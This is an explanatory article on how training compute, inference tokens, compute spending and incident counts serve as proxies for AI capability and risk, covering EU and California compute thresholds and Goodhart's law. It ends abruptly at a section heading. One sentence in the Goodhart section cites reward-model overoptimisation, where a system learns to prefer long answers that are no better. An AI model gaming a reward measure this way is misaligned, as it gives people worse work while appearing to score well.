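# Compute, Token and Incident Counts as Measures of AI Capability and Risk

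## What a proxy is and how substitution breaks it

A proxy is a quantity that people count because they cannot directly observe what they want to know. Doctors measure blood pressure, for example, because they cannot see a future stroke. In artificial intelligence (AI), people most want to know about capability, which is what a system can do, and harm, which is the damage it does. No one can measure either directly, so governments, companies and statisticians instead count the arithmetic used to build a model, the money companies spend on computers, the text that models process, and the accidents that reach a public list.

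A proxy's target is the thing it stands in for. Validating a proxy means checking it against separate evidence about the target. A proxy that passes this check may fail it later, even if the counts are still accurate.

Suppose a kind of work takes two forms, A and B, and a statistical office counts only A. People do 80 units of A and 20 of B in the first year, then 60 of each in the second. The office's count falls by 25%, from 80 to 60, while the total rises by 20%, from 100 to 120. Some of the work has moved from A to B. This is an example of substitution, a shift of activity or recording from what a proxy counts to what it does not count, or from one kind of unit to another.

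The size of the error depends on coverage, the share of the total that the office counts. Coverage was 80% in the first year and 50% in the second. An analyst who measured coverage in the first year and still assumed 80% in the second would estimate the second year's total at 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75, but the true total is 120. Such a change over time in the relation between a proxy and its target is called drift. The figures for A don't show drift, so the analyst can detect it only by measuring B again.

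Even the 20% rise holds only if a unit of B does as much as a unit of A. If it does half as much, the weighted total is 90 in both years.

### What people count in AI

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses on a task. Both are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes.

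The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lies closer to capability than any of these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates one score for each model from results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. No single benchmark can do this job for long, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that joins many of them into one scale:

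score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This was possible because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

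The resulting scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Because Epoch fits all the scores jointly, new results can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

The ECI is still a proxy. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent a model's capabilities, which they say "is of course not the case". In their own data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, provides some reassurance. It repeated part of its analysis with a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the results for two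 of its hypotheses had the same sign with both indexes, although the rival index covered only 55% of the papers. This is weaker evidence than agreement on the size of the results would be. Anyone who validates training compute against the ECI is still comparing it with another proxy, though a better one.

### Four kinds of substitution

Substitution between inputs means using one resource in place of another. A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question, but a law that sets its threshold in training compute counts only the extra compute used to train the larger model. The first reasoning models, which use more inference compute because they write out long intermediate working before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for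 models without such reasoning. Developers also train reasoning models differently, so inference compute does not explain the whole difference, but some of it is progress that a count of training compute could miss.

A unit can keep its name while the work it represents changes. A dollar spent on computing buys more arithmetic when chips improve. A token from a small model takes far less arithmetic than a token from a large one, and a passage adds as many tokens to the total the tenth time a program reads it as the first. A total in dollars or tokens can therefore double while the work behind it changes by a different amount.

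Substitution in recording leaves the events alone and changes the records. A recorded incident is one that somebody noticed, reported and got accepted into a list, so that, roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident is recorded

where exposure is the amount of use or testing in which an incident could have occurred. If journalists start looking for AI incidents and the last factor doubles, an incident database doubles its yearly entries with no additional harm. Moving borderline events from one category to another has a similar effect on the count for each category.

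The remaining kind of substitution occurs when people raise the count because someone rewards them for it. A company that ranks its employees by the tokens they use can expect them to use more tokens, whether or not they get more work done. Only this kind requires anyone to aim at the measure. In the other kinds, the count becomes misleading as a by-product of developers cutting costs, chipmakers improving chips or reporters following the news, so keeping the measure secret or auditing for cheats doesn't help.

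### Three tests of a proxy

The easiest test of a proxy is whether it correlates with its target across cases. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models, checked it on the rest, and found that the scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. This is a good result for the capability scores, but the held-out models were chosen at random and came from the same years as the others, so the check does not show whether the line will hold for next year's models.

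Predicting the target in a later period is harder. British monetary policy in the 1970s is an unusually clear example of failure. Economists had found a steady relation between the stock of money and a few other variables, mainly incomes, prices and interest rates, and the Bank of England's researchers thought it good enough to guide policy. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew faster than forecast in nine of them. In eight quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about once in twenty quarters. The test was lenient, because each forecast started from the actual money stock of the previous quarter. Forecasts of M1, a narrow measure of cash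 and money that people can spend at once, had errors that large in only two quarters.

Hacche's explanation was a change in banking. In 1971 the Bank of England dropped its ceilings on lending, and the large banks gave up their agreement on interest rates and began to compete for large deposits. Money that companies might have held in other assets moved into deposits that M3 counts. At times a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the loan in another at a profit, which raised M3 without any additional production or spending. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* called the old relation between money and income "merely a statistical correlation". That relation depended on how financial markets happened to work.

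The hardest test is whether the proxy moves with the target when someone intervenes. Medicine has thought about this longest, because drug trials often cannot wait for the outcome that patients care about. Investigators use a surrogate endpoint in its place, such as blood pressure for strokes. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate should give "unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint", as *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, quotes him. His central condition is that the surrogate S captures everything the treatment Z does to the rate λ at which patients reach the true endpoint:

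λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

If an investigator knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast of the true endpoint. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, turns this idea into four checks. The treatment must improve the true endpoint, it must improve the surrogate, the two must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the true endpoint must lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate.

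The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s is the standard cautionary example. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were known to be more likely to die, so the extra beats both correlated with death and predicted it. Several drugs suppressed them. The investigators confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo. Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more than twice as often as those on placebo. As a surrogate for death, the extra beats passed the first two tests but failed the third, because the drugs also affected survival through something other than the extra beats.

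Few surrogates meet Prentice's condition in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* rates the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The last of the four checks can also mislead in a small trial, where an effect can lose significance simply because there are too few patients. Still, the condition requires evidence of how an intervention affects the outcome, which a correlation alone doesn't provide. The equivalent for AI would be to take a rule or management order that changes a count, then check separately whether capability or harm changed with it.

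### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about failing proxies came out of the same monetary troubles. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper in Sydney that contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, according to *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The paper's reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), describes running the 1971 system as troublesome and at times unhappy. Most people now know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

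Companies and banks distorted M3 mostly by chasing interest margins and market share, and few of them can have cared what M3 was. Strathern's version, by contrast, suggests people gaming a number. Goodhart had warned inside the Bank, months before the reform, that substitution would make M3 misleading and that M1 would be the safer guide.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the one name covers.

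- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case 10 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 5 above on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this.
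- Extremal: selection pushes cases into a range where the old relation no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
- Causal: the person using the measure acts on it and changes the relation. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind that justified building them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an example from language models: if informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to prefer length will get longer answers that are no better.
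- Adversarial: other people with other goals react to the measure. The usual illustration, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal. When very large discrepancies are not too rare, searching for the highest scores increasingly finds cases where the measure is badly wrong.

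Substitution in response to reward fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law well. Other kinds of substitution fit less well, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes. The office that counted only A was not optimising anything, and the people who moved to B were not optimising with its count in mind.

### Why a proxy can suit one use and fail at another

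A first filter picks out cases for a closer look. It needs only a roughly correct ranking on one date, and some false alarms are acceptable because the closer look will catch them. Suppose that every firm in the example shifts from A to B in the same proportions. The firms with the most A are still the largest, so an inspector who visits the top ten by that count visits the right ten in either year. But if the inspector used the same count to measure the industry's growth, the industry would appear to have shrunk by a quarter. Unlike a ranking on one date, a trend is reliable only if the relation between the proxy and its target stays constant.

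The filter itself fails when firms shift from A to B by different amounts. A firm with 10 units of A and 110 of B is as large as one with 60 of each, yet it drops to the bottom of the list. The closer look will not correct that error, because only firms that pass the filter get one.

The ECI, by contrast, is better at tracking overall progress than at identifying dangerous models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the trend is clear. However, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so their exact order is uncertain. A more serious problem is that the index can miss dangerous models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, so a regulator who inspected only high-scoring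 models would miss a system that was expert only at breaking into computers.

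## Training compute as a legal threshold for capability

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute as a first filter for dangerous AI models. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, and the result is a single number that a statute can name. For a language model the usual formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

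where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is where the European Union drew its line.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

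The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite exceeding the compute threshold, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

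These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

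President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Developers of models above it had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, an early recognition that specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

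California adopted the 10^26 threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the European presumption but outside California's law.

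### The European figure since 2023

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, without reopening the Act itself. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex wrote that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, citing an internal note that MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments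 had urged one.

The threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25 through late November 2026, but the evidence is mostly the absence of any reported change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, through which member states coordinate on the Act, and mentions no new threshold. The newsletter could have missed a technical amendment, but a new threshold would have changed which companies fall under the strictest rules, so it was less likely to be overlooked.

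The threshold is hard to set partly because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, which keep getting larger, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. However, better training methods let developers reach the capabilities of a 2023 model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator who wants to supervise the current leaders should raise it as their models grow, but supervising every model capable of a certain kind of damage would mean lowering it as methods improve.

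### How well compute predicts test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, checked training compute against the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for guessing. Their regression is

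ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where y is a model's score and c its training compute. The term δ_t stands for the period of release and captures methods that the whole field shares. The term ν_j belongs to the developer and captures its private know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title. Whatever remains, ε, is specific to the model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which makes room for the fact that nobody can score above 100%.

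The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A score of 50% would rise to 69%, and a score of 80% to 90%.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. The developer accounts for another 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models. Compute is therefore a fairly weak signal for a filter that must pick the capable models out of everything on the market. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

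Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They took the best model of their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of their latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each model's score, in log-odds, into the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of the total for Llama and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of individual models' scores, whereas the 32% is a share of the differences among hundreds of models. A regulator can't conclude from the two models' figures that compute would rank this year's ten leading models correctly.

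The comparison does support a claim about growth. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the regression, the additional compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. These add up to 3.9, more than the actual increase, because GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

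Both the starting point and the endpoint of that comparison are uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the paper relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 793 models without the outside estimates, and compute remained the main source of progress among the top models. I worry more about the starting point's effect on the size of the result than on its direction.

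Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the sample, but GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The paper's figure of 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier is therefore too high.

The regression for large models matters more to a regulator than the average, because large models lie closer to the legal thresholds. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half.

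### What a fixed number of FLOP buys over time

A threshold fixed in FLOP drifts as training methods improve. The regression gives a way to measure this, by converting the period term into an equivalent multiple of compute:

M = 10^(δ_t / β_c) = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in late 2024 could thus reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2024 would have matched one trained with 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, but only the older model would have crossed the European threshold.

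The figure is rough, since the standard error of the period term alone gives a range of about 3.6 to 16. Progress was also uneven, with the regression placing the whole gain between the first and second of its three periods. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the same formula gives a factor of about 50, with a range of roughly 4 to 700. That group has only 61 models, so the data barely constrain the drift for the models that matter most for a legal threshold.

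Other estimates are similar in size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others, used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In their December 2025 paper on combining benchmarks into one scale, Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate algorithmic progress again. The new estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

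If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months for the three years after 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would match a 2023 model trained with about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The equivalent would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end of the confidence interval and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the fast end. Even at the slow end, the European threshold would exempt from notification some models that would have needed well over 10^25 FLOP with 2023 methods.

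Individual models vary widely around any such average. Mertens and colleagues find that, among models from the same developer and after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turn compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the scatter is symmetrical, models at the 10th and 90th percentiles that were both trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like typical models trained with 1.6 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. Some of this spread comes from specialisation or noise in a single test. The spread was 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark, which suggests that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

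The drift is largest among small models. The least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When smaller developers are included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate it. The 10^21.4 figure overstates the efficiency of this method, because it appears to cover only the last stage, and much of the compute behind Minitron went into training the larger model.

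### Replacing training with inference

The sample also ends in March 2025, so it misses most reasoning models, a limit that matters more every month. Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten released by then because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included the ten, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest contributor.

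A language model uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes. A user can raise the total by letting the model reason for longer, or by asking it many times and keeping the best answer. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), before the first reasoning models, that a developer could make up for about one order of magnitude less training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute for inference.

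A graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis shows this trade-off. A curve of equal capability joins the combinations that produce the same score, and is roughly L-shaped. Near the bend, either kind of compute can replace the other. On the vertical arm, the model has had so little training that more inference no longer helps, and on the horizontal arm, more training cannot make up for too little inference. A legal threshold on training compute is a vertical line on this graph. A model can reach a given capability without triggering the law wherever that capability's curve lies to the left of the line.

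In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers get their further gains by running models for longer after release, the shift could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". A model's capability would then depend partly on how much each user spends, so regulators could not determine it in advance from any facts about its training.

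Ord also described how developers can use inference compute to make better training data. A developer can let a model reason at length, collect its best answers and train a successor of similar size to produce them directly. The successor then gives good answers with less inference compute, and the developer can repeat the process. A rule that counts only the final training run would miss most of the compute used.

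*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning improved results on three science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. On those tests, a reasoning model just below the European threshold would perform like an ordinary model just below California's, which is ten times higher.

### The exchange rate in tokens

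Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure how far inference can replace training compute. The analysis comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose governance team proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The aim was to find out whether inference would defeat such a ban. The analysis groups benchmark results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averages the ten best in each group.

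On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures give less:

log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16

An exchange rate of 1.4 would mean 25 times as many tokens, not 14. The corrected rate is still within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave, but it means inference can replace training with less compute than the post concludes.

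Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. The effect depends on how much the models differ in size, which the GPQA figures do not include. The table applies the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token to three possible cases.

| Active parameters of the 10^24 model, relative to the 10^25 model | Additional inference compute | Orders of magnitude |
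|---|---|---|
| The same | 14.4 times | 1.16 |
| 0.71, the ratio between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 10.2 times | 1.01 |
| 0.32, if developers scale parameters and training data equally | 4.6 times | 0.66 |

In the last case, cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires less than a fivefold increase in inference compute. Long chains of reasoning make the required increase larger, because each new token takes somewhat more computation when there is more preceding text. A threshold set in FLOP requires measuring this trade-off in FLOP, which can't be done from the token counts alone.

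The comparison is also weak because the ten best results at each level come from different models, which may differ in release date and training method as well as compute. If the results at 1.6 million tokens come mostly from newer reasoning models, better training accounts for some of the apparent effect of inference.

Ruiloba Portilla's case for keeping thresholds rests more on the shape of the curves than on the exchange rate. In every half-year of data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. If that holds generally, training compute limits the score a model can reach, however many tokens it uses. Some of the levelling off must come from the tests, however, since a score cannot pass 100%. Over time, models have also generally been able to use more tokens before their scores level off, so the highest score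 possible with a given amount of training compute may be rising.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day and each has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The larger model, which took nine times as much compute to train, scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget, but which model gained more from additional tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to serve simulated customers.

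The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks. A small model that reasons for longer can therefore catch up on tasks within its range, but much less on tasks beyond it. This supports training-compute thresholds if the dangerous tasks are the hard ones. But two models are too few to establish a rule, and regulators setting a threshold would need to estimate how much training compute longer reasoning can replace for each kind of task that worries them.

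The evidence for Ord's route through training data is circumstantial. Developers increasingly train models that are small for their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Relative to the size that would make best use of that compute, models shrink by about 42% a year. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 under a different weighting that leaves out one outlying level. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data by long reasoning, but neither shows how much developers do this.

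### Why an inference threshold would drift too

If a legislator added a threshold for inference compute, it would be subject to the same drift. Ruiloba Portilla's curves move upwards over time, so newer models reach a given score with fewer tokens. An inference threshold set to match some capability today would be too high within a year or two.

Inference compute is also harder to count than training compute. Training is a large project with a beginning and an end, and one company usually runs it. Inference takes place in many sessions, often on other people's computers, and a difficult task can be divided among sessions. A developer that publishes a model's parameters may never learn how much compute people use to run it. A single index of training and inference compute would reflect a shift from one to the other, but it would still need regular recalibration as both became more efficient.

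### Filter or verdict

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the compute thresholds governments had written were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, by the usual formula, because Meta trained Llama on far more text. A compute threshold set between the two would still have covered only the weaker model.

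In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as an initial filter. They argue that exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results of that examination should decide which safeguards a model needs. They value compute because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it before they train or release a model, and outsiders can verify it. Testing for dangerous capabilities measures risk more directly, but it requires a finished model and costs much more to do for every model.

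Hooker's examples are strong evidence against using compute alone to judge a model's capability, but weaker evidence against using it to select models for closer examination. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork, which the European rebuttal procedure can limit. A capable model below the threshold is a more serious problem for Heim and Koessler, because it is never examined more closely. The Commission can designate such a model, but only if it learns about the model by other means.

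The disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold and how quickly that number grows. The threshold works well for models that advance the frontier through scale. It works worst for efficient small models, specialised models, and models that get their abilities from a larger model or through modest additional training. According to the European Commission, the AI Act treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, although a much smaller amount can change what a model does.

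The filter also depends on providers reporting their compute honestly. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil-society groups and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Heim and Koessler list external verification as one of the advantages of compute, but it only helps if regulators carry it out.

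Hooker and her critics agree more on how to fix compute thresholds than on what is wrong with them. She recommends thresholds that change as the field does, used alongside other measures of risk, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update and supplement the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, found training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost. It also advised combining compute with other measures for most purposes, such as a model's capabilities or the number of people who use it. California's law adopted only part of this advice, combining compute with revenue, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

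## Compute spending as a measure of progress

Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, and a prospectus or a leaked document sometimes reveals what an AI developer pays for computing. FLOP counts for the same companies are mostly outside estimates. Money is therefore a tempting stand-in for training compute, but converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

training compute = spending × share spent on training ÷ price per FLOP

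Spending on compute can grow at a different rate from training compute, because hardware prices and the share spent on training also change. If a company spends $100 on compute, half of it on training, at $1 a unit, it buys 50 units of training compute. The next year, its spending rises by 77%, hardware prices rise by 20% and the share spent on training falls to 40%. The company now spends $70.80 on training, which buys 59 units, an increase of only 18%. If prices had fallen by 20% instead, training compute would have risen by exactly 77%. An analyst who ignored both prices and shares would then have been right, but only because the two changes happened to cancel out.

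### The price of a FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between FLOP and dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The number of FLOP a dollar buys depends partly on a chip's utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a job achieves. For the Nvidia chips in their analysis, Denain and Wu assume rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 15–35% in ordinary training, so a dollar buys between 1.8 × 10^17 and 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. A developer that moves money from ordinary training to reinforcement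 learning therefore gets fewer FLOP per dollar, even if rents stay the same.

Hardware prices also rose in 2026, when memory chips ran short. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year from about $200 billion to $220 billion. The company attributed the increase to memory alone, according to *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026). If so, Amazon is paying 10% more for what it had planned to build. Amazon had a reason to blame its suppliers, since investors were watching for signs of overspending, but the shortage was real. According to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, WDC, SKHY Stock Jump After-Hours*, Apple expected its memory costs to keep climbing, and Samsung warned that the shortage could last until 2028.

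Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its forecast by $15 billion in the same month, but Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, SKHY Stocks Jump* quotes Alphabet's finance chief as attributing this mainly to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity". An industry total doesn't distinguish this increase, which was mostly in quantity, from Amazon's, which was due to price. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* explains that Microsoft's forecast changed only because of its accounting.

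### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute to serve users and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the combined total, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The other $4.5 billion for research and development went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and unreleased models.

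These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute as one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If the cost was spread over four years, research and development cost $7 billion and the share of final runs was even smaller. The serving figure excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

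Denain and Wu repeated the calculation using the prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

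Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how quickly such shares can change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use rose from about half of the bill to at least 66%. Spending on these uses grew almost fivefold, while the total bill grew less than fourfold. An analyst who assumed a constant share would have underestimated how fast Anthropic's research spending grew, the opposite of the error in the worked example.

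### Why GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training

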